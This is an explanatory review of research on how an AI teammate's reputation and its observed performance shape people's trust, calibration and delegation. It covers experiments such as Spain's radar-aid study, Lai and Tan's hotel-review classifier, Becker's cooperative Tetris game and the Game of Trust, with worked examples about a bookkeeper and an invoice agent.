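# Reputation and observed performance in people's trust in AI teammates

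## What it means to trust an AI teammate the right amount

Trust in automation is a field of psychology and engineering that studies when people depend on machines and whether they should. Some of this research now covers AI agents that work with a person on a shared task. That person learns about the agent from what other people tell her before she starts and from what she then sees it do.

Suppose a bookkeeper joins a team in which an AI agent assigns incoming invoices to accounts. Her colleagues tell her that it rarely makes mistakes, but it gets two wrong out of the first ten invoices she goes through with it. She can leave the eleventh to the agent or assign it herself.

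Her colleagues' praise is the agent's *reputation*, the information a person receives about it from others before working with it. The eight correct invoices and two wrong ones are its *observed performance*, its successes and failures as she sees them during the work. (If she overlooks an error, it counts as a success.) The reputation and observed performance conflict here, though perhaps less than she feels. If errors fall at random, an agent with 90% accuracy has about a 19% chance of making exactly two errors in ten invoices, and an agent with 60% accuracy has about a 12% chance. So what she saw fits a very good agent slightly better than a mediocre one, but the agent could be either.

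### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives one of the field's most widely used definitions of trust: the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and "vulnerability." Vulnerability means that the person stands to lose something if the agent fails. If nothing they care about depends on the agent, the question of trusting it does not come up.

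*Reliance* is what a person does with the agent, such as accepting its answer or leaving a decision to it. *Delegation* is the form of reliance in which the person hands the agent a choice or a task. *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (2025) describes delegation as a transfer of decision-making autonomy and control. This goes further than taking advice, because a person who takes advice still makes the decision.

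Some researchers tie trust more closely to action. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, which comes from research on trust between people in organisations, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does. Others define trust as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See object that behaviour has too many other causes. An operator's workload and her confidence in her own ability also affect whether she uses a machine, so a researcher who defines trust as use will attribute their effects to trust.

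Their alternative borrows from Ajzen and Fishbein's work on attitudes, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Suppose the bookkeeper believes that the agent misreads foreign invoices. She feels uneasy about it and intends to check those invoices herself. But at the end of the month two hundred invoices are waiting, so she lets the agent process them all, relying on it heavily despite her low trust.

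People can also trust automation and not use it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it, and cases where engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The bookkeeper might think the agent is excellent and still type in a simple invoice herself, because that takes ten seconds and opening the agent takes thirty. Someone who saw her avoid the agent would be wrong to conclude that she distrusts it.

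### Calibration

In a review of trust in AI, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trust and reliance, which belong to the person, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the agent. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in an agent and how reliable the agent is at the task in hand. Lee and See show this on a graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. *Overtrust* lies above the diagonal, and they connect it with misuse. *Undertrust*, which they call "distrust", lies below it, and they connect it with disuse, the rejection of a capable system.

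Their cases come from transport and industry. An automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Both are primarily cases of bad reliance. It is reasonable to infer that the crew's attitude was at fault, but the inference rests on what they failed to do.

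Badly calibrated trust can make a team less accurate. Suppose the bookkeeper, working alone, gets 70 invoices in 100 right. If the agent gets 60 right and she delegates everything to it, the team gets 60 right, 10 fewer than she would have alone. If the agent gets 90 right and she refuses to use it, the team gets 70 right, 20 fewer than it could have. In both cases the loss is the difference between her accuracy and the agent's. So the right amount of reliance depends on her accuracy as much as on the agent's, whereas well-calibrated trust depends only on the agent's.

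A larger error in trust can do less harm than a smaller one. If she thinks the 90% agent is right 75% of the time, her trust is 15 points too low, but she still delegates because 75% is above her own 70%, and she loses nothing. If she thinks the 60% agent is right 72% of the time, her trust is only 12 points too high, but she delegates and gets 10 more invoices wrong than she would have alone. She could also know that the better agent is right 90% of the time and still refuse it because she wrongly believes she is right 95% of the time. Her trust in the agent would then be perfectly calibrated, but her reliance on it would be as bad as it could be. Measures of appropriate reliance therefore have to account for what the person could have done without the agent.

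Lee and See add two further properties that a single comparison of trust with reliability would miss. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust. For example, the bookkeeper might assume that every agent is right about 75% of the time. If one agent is right 60% of the time and another 90%, her estimate is correct on average, but she delegates to both and loses 10 invoices in every 100 to the weaker one.

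*Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of what the agent does (functional specificity) or to a particular time and situation (temporal specificity). The gain from functional specificity is easy to work out. Suppose that 80 of the 100 invoices are routine and 20 are unusual, and that she and the 90% agent differ in where they go wrong:

| Correct invoices | Routine (80) | Unusual (20) | All (100) |
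|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper alone | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Agent alone | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Agent on routine, bookkeeper on unusual | 78 | 16 | 94 |

Someone who trusts the agent on either every invoice or none can get 90 at best, while someone who trusts it only on routine invoices gets 94. If both errors she saw in her first ten invoices were on unusual ones, they are evidence about where to use the agent, and she would waste that evidence by trusting it less on all invoices.

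Temporal specificity is harder to get right. Lee and See want trust to follow moment-to-moment changes in the automation's *capability*, for instance when the situation changes. But people see outcomes, which vary by luck even when capability stays the same. A bookkeeper whose trust in an AI teammate dropped sharply after each of its errors would seem very responsive but would mostly be reacting to chance.

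*User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) measured how closely people's trust in a system followed its accuracy. Twenty-one participants, most of them students, judged whether drinking glasses were good or faulty, using only a warning light from a simulated quality monitor. Each participant judged 30 glasses with each of four monitors, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. After every glass, participants saw its true condition and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Over the last five glasses with each monitor, average trust followed the monitors' accuracy almost perfectly (r = 0.9996).

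The correlation shows that people as a group learned to tell the monitors apart within 30 trials, but not that any of them trusted a monitor the right amount. It appears to rest on four averages, one for each monitor. Yu and colleagues had also rescaled each person's ratings so that their lowest became 0 and their highest became 1, which makes a participant who only moved between 6 and 7 look like one who used the whole scale. Even before rescaling, no point on the 7-point scale meant "right 80% of the time", so the ratings couldn't be compared directly with a monitor's accuracy.

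### Where reputation and experience belong

In 2015 Hoff and Bashir extended Lee and See's account with a three-layer model, which McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It is fairly stable and varies with age, culture and personality. *Situational* trust depends on the circumstances, including the difficulty and risk of the task and the person's workload, confidence and mood. *Learned* trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system.

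McGrath and colleagues describe learned trust as a response to the technology's performance, which would not cover praise from the bookkeeper's colleagues. Yu and colleagues make room for it by dividing learned trust into two kinds. *Initial learned* trust consists of whatever the person knew about the system before using it, such as its reputation or brand awareness. *Dynamic learned* trust develops as she uses the system and finds out how reliable, predictable and useful it is. So the bookkeeper's initial learned trust came from her colleagues, and the two wrong invoices affected her dynamic learned trust. The glass experiment gives some idea of how much such failures lower trust. On the rescaled range from 0 to 1, a single failure lowered it by 0.17 on average and two failures in a row lowered it by 0.32.

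The other layers matter because they vary from person to person and from day to day, even when reputation and performance stay the same. Two bookkeepers could hear the same praise of an AI teammate, see it make the same errors, and trust it to very different degrees. People who tend to trust automation don't necessarily trust it too much. Lee and See report a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured this tendency with a "complacency" scale. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system, though they say this still needs investigation.

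Reputation and observed performance also differ in what a person can learn from them. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Colleagues can tell her about all three, for example that the agent rarely errs, that it compares each invoice with last year's ledger, and that its makers built it for firms like theirs. When she watches the agent, she sees only its performance directly and has to infer the rest. But the influence of hearsay depends partly on whether the listener can connect other people's situations with her own. If the colleagues handled only domestic invoices, she can learn little from their praise about how the agent handles foreign ones.

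### Questionnaires and choices

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts measures of trust in automation into self-reports, behavioural measures (such as delegation and the rate at which people follow a system's advice) and physiological signals such as skin conductance. Research on reputation and performance mostly uses *self-reported trust*, which people state in a questionnaire, and *behavioural trust*, which researchers infer from people's choices.

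Researchers can use questionnaires to explore the reasons behind an attitude. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) had a power-grid operator rate statements about whether a system was reliable, competent and understandable, and about faith in it and personal attachment to it. They point out that the answers measure perceived reliability, which may differ from actual reliability. Li and colleagues complain that questionnaires capture trust as static, but that depends partly on how often the researcher asks. Yu and colleagues asked after every glass, though some participants found 30 rounds too long.

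A choice to delegate happens during the work and, at least outside the laboratory, has consequences for the person if it goes wrong. (In the glass experiment, participants knew that the $100 they won or lost on each decision was fictitious.) But as Lee and See warned, delegation doesn't depend on trust alone. When the bookkeeper delegates at month's end, her choice reflects her workload as well as her trust.

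It is unsettled how well measures of trust and reliance agree. Yu and colleagues scored reliance by how consistently people's decisions depended on the monitor's light. Someone who always followed the light scored 1, someone who followed it half the time scored 0, and someone who always did the opposite of what it indicated also scored 1. They expected people to do the opposite if the monitor was right only 10% or 20% of the time, which would combine very low trust with very high reliance, but they did not test such a monitor. Among the monitors they tested, trust and reliance were closely correlated for the 70% monitor (r = 0.977), less so for the 80% one (0.673) and not at all for the 90% one (0.06). From trial 19 onwards the correlations were high for all of them, between 0.76 and 0.92, and Yu and colleagues conclude that a system could infer its user's trust from behaviour. The evidence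 for this is weak, because the correlations are between group averages, which are little guide to any one person, and the averages are smoothed over ten trials at a time, which leaves only about seven overlapping points from trial 19 onwards.

Timing also complicates the comparison. In the cooperative Tetris experiment reported in *Performance rather than reputation affects humans’ trust towards an artificial agent* (Becker, Spannagl and colleagues, 2025), participants filled in questionnaires before and after play but delegated during it. If an influence shows up in the first questionnaire but not in the delegation, this may be because attitudes differ from behaviour or because the two were measured at different times.

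### Teammates and tools

McGrath and colleagues take their criteria for a human-AI team largely from O'Neill and colleagues. The team needs at least one person and one autonomous agent with a shared objective. They must depend on each other to reach it, and each must contribute something the other lacks. McGrath and colleagues add that the work must go beyond a single encounter and that the person and agent must respond to each other's input over time. Becker, in *An agent's reputation and skill affect self-reported trust differently from behavioral trust* (2024), describes the system more briefly as no longer a tool but "a partner with agency".

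By these criteria, the glass-inspection monitor is a tool, and so is much of the automation covered in Lee and See's review. Their concepts apply easily to teammates, but their findings may not, and McGrath and colleagues expect trust in teams to develop somewhat differently.

An AI teammate's performance is harder to observe than the quality monitor's. A person who uses the monitor sees for every glass whether the light was right, but a team's result depends on both members. Becker found that the team's score in the Tetris game depended on the participant's ability as well as the agent's. If the bookkeeper quietly corrects the agent's mistakes all month and the accounts have no errors, her colleagues will go on praising the agent.

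## How reputation sets trust before the first interaction

The bookkeeper's colleagues told her that the agent rarely makes mistakes. She might instead have read a description of it, heard that experts built it, recognised its maker's name or seen its score on a test. Any of these could change how much she trusts the agent before she sees it assign an invoice.

Lee and See distinguish three ways people come to trust a machine. The *analytic* way is to work out from evidence when the machine is reliable. The *analogical* way is to put the machine in a category, for instance by its brand name, and trust it as much as others of that kind. The *affective* way is to go by how the machine makes one feel. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) cites a study by Kim and Moon in which people's trust in online banks depended on the colours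 and text of the websites rather than on what the banks could do.

Most reputation shapes trust by analogy, because people who haven't used an agent have little evidence to analyse. People are bad at using accuracy figures, even though these do give them something to analyse, since they can compare the agent's accuracy with their own.

### Written descriptions

A description can cover more than the other forms of reputation, including what the agent is for, who made it, how it works and how it did in tests. Spain measured how much a description alone could change trust. About 80 students who were about to search distorted radar images for enemy targets each read one of two descriptions of the automated aid they would use. One described "Super Contrast Detector", which came from the top military research firm in the US, had highly effective algorithms and was already in use in the Middle East.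 The other described "Contrast Detector", which came from a small technical college in the Midwest, had relatively ineffective algorithms and had fallen short of the military standard in recent tests.

The two aids performed identically. Before using them, students gave the "expert" aid an average trust rating of 4.82 on a 7-point scale and the "novice" aid 3.64. The gap is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

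Some of the effect may come from students repeating what they had just read. Before they could continue, they had to correctly answer all of Spain's questions about the aid's expertise and performance. A student who has just confirmed that an aid's algorithms are ineffective is unlikely to then call it trustworthy. The descriptions also combined who built the aid with how well it worked, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a prestigious maker alone would have raised trust. Neither description included the aid's accuracy. "Relatively ineffective" could mean right 60% or 85% of the time, and a student who is right 70% of the time should treat those two aids very differently.

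A description can also raise trust without praising the machine's record. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan had 40 students search X-ray images of luggage for knives with an automated aid. One group knew only that they would have an aid. The other read about its development and functions, and that it was new and its credibility was not yet established. Trust averaged 6.90 with the description and 5.59 without it. Madhavan measured trust after each block of 200 images, though, so the ratings partly reflect experience with the aid. The description may have affected how students interpreted the aid's errors as well as what they expected of it.

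Madhavan concludes that the description led people to use the aid more appropriately, but the evidence is only partly convincing. Knives appeared in 20% of the images. If an aid is right 70% of the time both on bags with knives and on bags without, it is right about 90% of the time when it reports no knife, but only about 37% of the time when it reports one. With the 70% aid, students who had read the description agreed with 74% of its "no knife" reports, compared with 63% for the others, and this probably helped them. They also seemed to agree more often when the aid reported a knife (62% against 55%, averaged over a 70% and a 90% aid). With the 70% aid, the extra agreement would mostly have produced false alarms. But this difference did not meet Madhavan's threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so it may not be real.

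Spain also describes a 2008 luggage-screening experiment by Merritt and Ilgen. They told some participants that the machine was accurate, predictable and dependable, and others that it was inaccurate, unpredictable and prone to breakdowns. Participants' perceptions of the machine affected their trust more than its actual characteristics did. Here too, participants completed the trust questionnaire after the task, when their perceptions would have reflected both the description and what they had seen.

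### Expert and novice advisers

The researchers use *pedigree* to mean an adviser's credentials, usually "expert" or "novice". People who know an adviser's category must still guess how good advisers in that category are, and their guess may depend on whether the adviser is a human or a machine.

Spain reports that participants in Madhavan and Wiegmann's 2007 study screened 200 pieces of simulated luggage for contraband with help from an adviser. The adviser was human or automated, an expert or a novice, and right 70% or 90% of the time. Participants trusted experts more than novices. When the automated adviser was right only 70% of the time, participants at first followed the expert's warnings more often than the novice's, but by the end they followed the novice's more often.

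Their estimates of reliability showed a similar reversal. Participants thought the expert machine was more reliable than the novice machine when both were right 90% of the time, but less reliable when both were right 70% of the time. The same errors seem to have counted for more when they came from an expert. Spain explains this with what Dzindolet and colleagues call the *perfect automation schema*, the expectation that a machine will not make mistakes. Errors are easy to remember because they violate this expectation, and calling the machine an expert presumably strengthens it. A good reputation can therefore make an unreliable agent seem even less reliable once people start using it.

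Madhavan's (2005) dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, supervised by Wiegmann, compares human and automated advisers more directly. In a luggage-screening task, participants depended more on novice machines than on novice humans. But when expert machines made errors, participants' dependence on them dropped significantly relative to their dependence on expert humans. Participants may have understood "novice" differently in the two cases. A novice human is a trainee, but people may expect even a new machine to be good at repetitive visual work.

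*Who's the real expert here?* found the opposite bias. Its participants chose a route for a military convoy through an area with improvised bombs and insurgents, and they trusted human advisers more than automated ones unless the automated adviser's pedigree was far greater. In Madhavan's experiment, participants always trusted automation more. *Who's the real expert here?* followed the same approach as Madhavan and Wiegmann in describing the advisers, so wording is unlikely to explain the difference.

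The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. People might expect a machine to be good at finding shapes in an X-ray and bad at guessing what insurgents will do. Each experiment used only one task, so neither can confirm this. The experiments are also more than a decade apart, and people's expectations of machines changed in that time and have changed again since. A bookkeeper who uses a chatbot every day may associate quite different things with an "expert" AI agent than a student did in 2005.

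In a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra, participants decided three law cases with the help of an attorney's notes and an "expert" computer system. The notes always contained the correct answer and the computer was always wrong, yet participants relied on the computer too much. Those who followed it also put in less mental effort than those who used the notes. Spain points out that Dijkstra had no comparison group with a less expert system. Participants may have deferred to the word "expert" or taken any short answer that spared them from working through the notes.

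### Stated accuracy

An accuracy figure is more precise than a pedigree, but a person still needs to know what it means for the task. Getting 50% right is far better than guessing if the bookkeeper's agent has to choose among a hundred accounts, but no better than tossing a coin if it only has to decide whether an invoice is genuine or fake.

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, studied a two-way choice of this kind. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with about 80 workers in each condition. Some saw the predictions of a classifier, a simple model by current standards, which was right 87% of the time. All the workers had first practiced on three reviews with the correct answers, so those who saw predictions had very little experience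 of the classifier to weigh against what Lai and Tan told them about it.

Workers who had no help were right 51.1% of the time, about chance. Those who saw the predictions without an accuracy figure were right 61.9% of the time, and those who also read that the classifier was about 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time. Anyone who rejects a prediction in a two-way choice must give the opposite answer, so these scores give a rough estimate of how often people followed the classifier. If they were equally likely to follow right and wrong predictions, they followed about 66% of predictions without the figure and 83% with it. The true rates are probably a little lower, because people followed right predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones.

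Lai and Tan then falsely told other workers that the same classifier was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. They use "trust" to mean the share of predictions that people followed, which is a measure of reliance. This share fell only slightly as the stated accuracy fell. Even workers told that the classifier was 50% accurate followed it more often than workers given no figure, and were right significantly more often as a result.

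They did better only because the claim was false. Had it been true, following the classifier would not have improved their accuracy and would hardly have lowered it, since they were at chance on their own. The same mistake would do more harm to the bookkeeper, who does much better than chance without help.

Lai and Tan found that a few extra words removed most of the effect. They told some workers that the classifier was about 50% accurate and added that this meant it was "correct 5 out of 10 times". These workers followed about 10% fewer predictions than those who saw only the percentage, and their accuracy was about 7% lower. On both measures, they did not differ significantly from workers who had no accuracy figure. Lai and Tan connect this to earlier research in which people understood uncertainty better as a frequency than as a probability. Perhaps workers took "50% accurate" as a middling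 grade but could more easily picture the five wrong predictions when they read "5 out of 10 times".

The frequency explanation did not fully correct people's reliance. Workers who ignored the classifier and answered at chance would have agreed with it about half the time. Those who got the explanation followed the classifier about as often as people who knew nothing about its accuracy, or around two-thirds of the time on the estimate above. Lai and Tan also used the explanation only with the 50% and 60% claims. With a more accurate classifier, it might make people more willing to follow the advice, or it might also draw attention to failures and reduce justified reliance.

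Another of Lai and Tan's conditions suggests why even a figure that amounts to a coin toss would raise reliance. They highlighted words in the reviews as if these words explained the classifier's prediction. When the highlighted words were the ones with the most weight in the model, people followed 78.7% of predictions. When the words were chosen at random, people still followed 73.4%, significantly more than with no highlighting. Together with Madhavan's luggage experiment, this suggests that people trust a machine more when they have more information about it, almost whatever the information is. But the frequency explanation added words and lowered reliance, which is evidence that content matters too. People seem to respond to the content when they can easily see what it means for the decision they are making.

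### Benchmark scores, makers' names and labels

A benchmark score is a stated accuracy on a fixed set of test problems. A buyer can use it to compare agents that took the same test, but she can't tell from the score how similar the test is to her own work.

The 87% in Lai and Tan's experiment was a score of this kind. It came from 320 reviews that they had held back when training the classifier. All the reviews were about 20 Chicago hotels. The genuine ones came from TripAdvisor, and paid Mechanical Turk workers wrote the deceptive ones. Participants judged the same 320 reviews, so the score applied exactly to their task. Someone who used the classifier on restaurant reviews, or on fakes written by a hotel's own staff, could not assume the same accuracy. Lai and Tan also advise caution about high accuracy in deception detection more generally.

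A single score also averages over easy and hard cases, so the bookkeeper could not tell from "90%" that the agent is worse than she is on unusual invoices.

A maker's name gives even less information about the particular agent. People may extend their opinion of the company to its product, which is reasonable if the company's products are all about equally good. Similarly, Swan and colleagues concluded in a 1999 meta-analysis that customers' trust in a salesperson comes mostly from the firm's reputation, and only to some extent from how the salesperson behaves. But an AI company may sell several models under one name, and a user who knows only the name can't tell whether she has a strong one or a weak one.

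Reputation mattered less in *Trust Change in Information Technology Products* (McKnight, Liu and Pentland, 2020), which surveyed educated young adults who were encountering news about a technology product. Most of their perceptions of the product, including its reputation, did not predict how the news changed their trust. Whether the news got their attention and whether they could make sense of it mattered more. This is weaker evidence against reputation than it looks, because the survey was about changes in trust. A person who already trusts a product because of its reputation has little reason to trust it more after reading good news about it. Reputation could therefore strongly affect how much people trust a product without predicting how their trust changes.

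Other labels describe the kind of system. *Whose Wisdom?* (2025) examined people's snap judgments of decision-support systems. It varied whether the advice came from a machine-learning algorithm or from the pooled opinions of a crowd, and whether it drew on a small, medium or large amount of data. A user can easily take "large" to mean "accurate", even though a thousand people can share a misconception and a large dataset may contain few cases like the user's own.

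### Reputation among other influences on trust

These experiments show that reputation can affect trust, but not how much it matters compared with other factors. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, seem better suited to that question.

One such analysis covers 338 studies of trust between people, published between 1974 and 2018. In the experiments, people with good reputations seemed more trustworthy than people with poor ones, by an average of 0.37 standard deviations (d = 0.37). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for someone with a good reputation was higher than about 64% of the ratings for people with a poor one. Of the ten influences that experimenters varied, only reputation and closeness (d = 0.22) had statistically significant effects.

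However, the ten influences included attractiveness, gender, group membership and whether people met in person or online, but not how reliably someone performed. Reputation stood out less in the correlational studies, which did cover performance. Its correlation with perceived trustworthiness was 0.27, about the same as performance (0.28) and lower than reliability (0.32) or expertise (0.41). The correlation for a person's general propensity to trust was 0.22.

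In 2021, before most people had used a capable chatbot, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* pooled 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. The many predictors included the AI's reliability and its anthropomorphism, or how human it seems, and some had no bearing on how well the AI performed.

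The two analyses did not compare the same influences, so they can't show that people judge each other by reputation and machines by reliability. Experiments on machines provide more evidence about reliability because a researcher can program a machine to be wrong exactly 30% of the time, which is much harder to arrange with a person. The outcomes also differ, since most of the studies of people measured how trustworthy someone seemed, while the AI analysis covered trust in the system.

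"Reputation" was also a broad category in the studies of people. It included hypothetical scenarios in which someone had behaved dishonestly or altruistically, so participants learned what the person had done as well as what others thought of him. Some of the 0.37 may therefore reflect observed behaviour.

Spain described the aid in extreme terms and told students outright how well it worked, so his gap of 1.1 standard deviations doesn't show that reputation matters three times as much for machines as for people. An experimenter has to vary both what people hear about an agent and how well it performs to find out whether reputation or reliability matters more for that agent.

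## Experiments that set reputation against performance

Becker and colleagues varied both reputation and performance in their cooperative Tetris experiment. Each of the 253 participants read that a virtual agent had either a high or a low reputation, then played with that agent, which performed either well or badly. Some participants therefore played with an agent whose performance contradicted its reputation. Outside the laboratory, good agents tend to have good reputations, which makes it hard to tell whether people are responding to reputation or performance.

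In Tetris, players fit differently shaped pieces together to fill complete rows. According to a conference abstract by Becker that seems to describe the same experiment, participants could choose one of four pieces and place it without time pressure, or let the agent choose the piece. Becker used the delegated turns to measure behavioural trust. Participants answered the first of the two trust questionnaires immediately after the text about the agent's reputation.

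Participants' first ratings of the agent followed its reputation. Once the game began, they delegated according to how well the agent performed, and their final ratings followed its performance too. Reputation no longer had a detectable effect on either, which Becker and colleagues describe as performance immediately overriding reputation.

Reputation's effect disappeared from the final questionnaire as well as from delegation, so it is unlikely that participants still believed what they had read but didn't act on it.

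Ratings also changed most between the two questionnaires when reputation and performance conflicted. This might suggest that surprise made people react more strongly, but the same pattern would appear if nobody was surprised. Suppose the first rating depends only on reputation and the last only on performance, with these invented numbers on a 10-point scale:

| Reputation | Performance | Trust before | Trust after | Change |
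|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| High | Low | 7 | 4 | −3 |
| Low | High | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Low | Low | 5 | 4 | −1 |

Trust changes by 3 points where reputation and performance conflict and by 1 point where they agree, because people start with different levels of trust and end at the same level. If people had also felt let down, those who expected a good agent would have rated a bad one lower than everyone else did. Reputation would then have affected the final ratings in the opposite direction from the first ones, but Becker detected no such effect.

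How much the agent's skill affected participants' final trust also depended on how well they played. The effect could plausibly be larger for either strong or weak players. A strong player can more easily tell a good choice of piece from a poor one, so she may learn more from watching the agent. But a weak player gains more from a skilled partner and may appreciate it more.

### Trying out a new tool

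Becker and colleagues suggest that reputation influenced behaviour less than expected because the agent was "a novel tool that affords exploration", meaning that people could try it and see what happened. With no time pressure, a participant risks little by letting the agent choose one piece. She might do so whether she had read good or bad things about it, out of curiosity or to check what she had read. The bookkeeper could similarly test her agent on a batch of last year's invoices, which she has already assigned correctly.

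If people tried the agent regardless of what they had read about it, reputation would not affect even their first decision to delegate. If experience instead outweighed reputation, people would delegate more to the well-regarded agent at first, and the gap would close as they watched it play.

Looking at the turns before a participant had seen the agent choose anything could separate the effect of reputation from that of observed performance. Each participant would have very few such turns, so the comparison would be noisy. An average over the whole game would easily miss a difference that lasted only two or three turns.

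Exploration alone also can't explain the final questionnaire results. Curiosity can lead people to try an agent, but they still have to decide how much weight to give what they saw. Perhaps people tried the agent out of curiosity and then gave more weight to what they saw than to the text. Becker and colleagues varied reputation and performance, but not how new the agent was or how freely people could try it, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

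### The Game of Trust

In another experiment, reputation did affect trust in a teammate over repeated play. Hafizoglu and Sen (2018), in *Reputation Based Trust In Human-Agent Teamwork Without Explicit Coordination*, recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and introduced the agent teammate with either a positive or a negative reputation. Participants trusted the agent more after a positive introduction than after a negative one.

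Participants played the Game of Trust, in which a person and an agent share a task made up of identical small units. Hafızoğlu and Sen (2018), in *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork*, set out the rules and used them with words to transcribe from audio. Each round has five steps:

1. Both players learn how many words the team has to transcribe.
2. Each decides how many to do without knowing what the other will choose. They cannot communicate or divide the words beforehand.
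3. Each pays a cost for every word out of an individual account.
4. If they reach the required total between them, they split a reward equally. If they fall short, neither gets anything, and both still pay their costs.
5. Both find out whether the team succeeded and how many words the other player did.

In the transcription version, a game had five rounds of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 words. Players started with 45 units, each word cost 1 unit, and the team's reward was 1.75 units for each word in the task. The reputation experiment may have used other numbers, but these are enough to show how trust affects a player's choice.

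In the first round the reward is 10.5 units, or 5.25 for each player. If both players do three words, each gains 2.25. If the person does three and the agent only two, the team fails and she loses 3. She can protect herself by doing four words, which earns her a gain of 1.25 whether the agent does two or three, though one word is wasted if it does three.

So doing the extra word leaves her 1 unit worse off if the agent would have done its half, and 4.25 units better off if it would not. If she is certain the agent will do two or three words, she should stop at three only if she is at least 81% sure it will do three. In the 14-word round, the threshold is about 92%. A reputation that raised her confidence from 75% to 90% should therefore change what she does in the first round but not in the last.

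She could avoid the question by doing all but one of the words, since each player has to do at least one. But from the third round on, this would cost her more than her half of the reward, so she eventually has to rely on the agent if she wants to gain anything.

Hafizoglu and Sen also found that the influence of reputation depended on the combination of a participant's expertise at the game and their expectations of the agent. Newcomers may rely on reputation because they don't know how much a reasonable partner contributes and have little else to go on. But experts might take a warning more seriously because they better understand how much a lazy partner could hurt their results. Expectations could matter because people learn little from a negative introduction if they already expect the agent to do less than its share.

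Their result shows that reputation can influence trust in a teammate whom people then observe. It doesn't flatly contradict the Tetris experiment, because a difference in trust over a whole game can come mostly from its early rounds. In their study of past experience, an initial difference did narrow as people kept playing.

### Differences between the two games

The games differ in several ways that could explain the results, but neither group of researchers tested these possible explanations against each other.

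What other people say about an agent's intentions may remain useful for longer in the Game of Trust than reputation does in Tetris, because players have to judge whether the agent is willing to contribute. The Tetris agents differed in skill, and a skilled partner will probably still be skilled on the next turn. In the Game of Trust, the task is to transcribe words, which anyone can do, so an agent that does too few has chosen to. An agent that did its half of a 6-word task might not do its half of a 14-word one, so previous rounds are weaker evidence about the next.

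The trust questions may have widened this difference. In the transcription version, each trust score averaged a participant's answers about whether they trusted the teammate, whether it was fair and whether it worked responsibly. Someone who has heard that a partner is selfish may doubt its fairness even after it does its half of the work, because they can attribute the good behaviour to calculation, whereas a run of good moves in Tetris is harder to explain away.

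The games also differ in when people see what the agent does. In Tetris, participants can compare the piece the agent has chosen with the gaps on the board. In the Game of Trust, they must commit before they learn how much effort the agent made, so reputation can influence their first decision more. After the first round, however, the Game of Trust gives clearer feedback. Participants don't have to interpret a count such as three of six words, whereas a Tetris piece that looks like a poor choice might turn out well two turns later. Hidden effort could therefore explain an influence of reputation on early choices better than a lasting one.

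The third difference is how much a player can lose by trying the agent out. One badly chosen piece sets the Tetris team back a little, but a player in the Game of Trust who relies on a partner that falls short loses her share of the reward as well as her effort. The larger loss could make people depend more on what they have heard about the agent. However, a cautious player can do extra words and still see exactly how much the agent did, so the possible loss should affect how many words she does more than what she eventually thinks of the agent. It therefore explains Hafizoglu and Sen's main finding less well, because that finding concerned trust.

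The results may also differ because one introduction was more persuasive than the other, or because the Tetris players had many more turns to learn. How quickly reputation should fade depends on how much experience a person's first belief counts for, and a simple formula describes this relationship. Reputation might still affect trust after five rounds but no longer do so after fifty Tetris pieces.

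### Why no detectable effect is not zero effect

Becker and colleagues could not detect an effect of reputation once play had begun, but a small effect may have remained. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A real difference can fail this test if the participants vary too much or if there are too few of them.

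With 253 people, the high-reputation and low-reputation groups have about 126 each. The standard error of the difference between their averages, which measures how much that difference varies by chance, is √(1/126 + 1/126), or about 0.126 standard deviations. To be statistically significant, the observed difference has to be larger than 1.96 × 0.126, or about 0.25 standard deviations.

If the true difference were exactly 0.25, the experiment would find it only about half the time, because chance would push the observed difference below the threshold as often as above it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding a true effect (80% *power*), which requires a true difference of (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.126, or about 0.35 standard deviations. If reputation had a true effect of 0.2, a simple comparison would miss it about two times in three.

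For comparison, the difference between Spain's "expert" and "novice" descriptions was 1.1 standard deviations before people used the aid. If playing with an agent reduced a difference of that size to 0.2, an experiment with 253 people would almost certainly detect it before play and probably miss it afterwards. That result would support the conclusion that reputation had become much less important, but not that it had stopped mattering.

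The practical importance of an effect of 0.2 standard deviations depends on the setting. If people delegate 40% of their turns on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an effect of this size would change delegation by 5 percentage points. That hardly matters in a game, but it would matter to a company whose agents process a million invoices a month.

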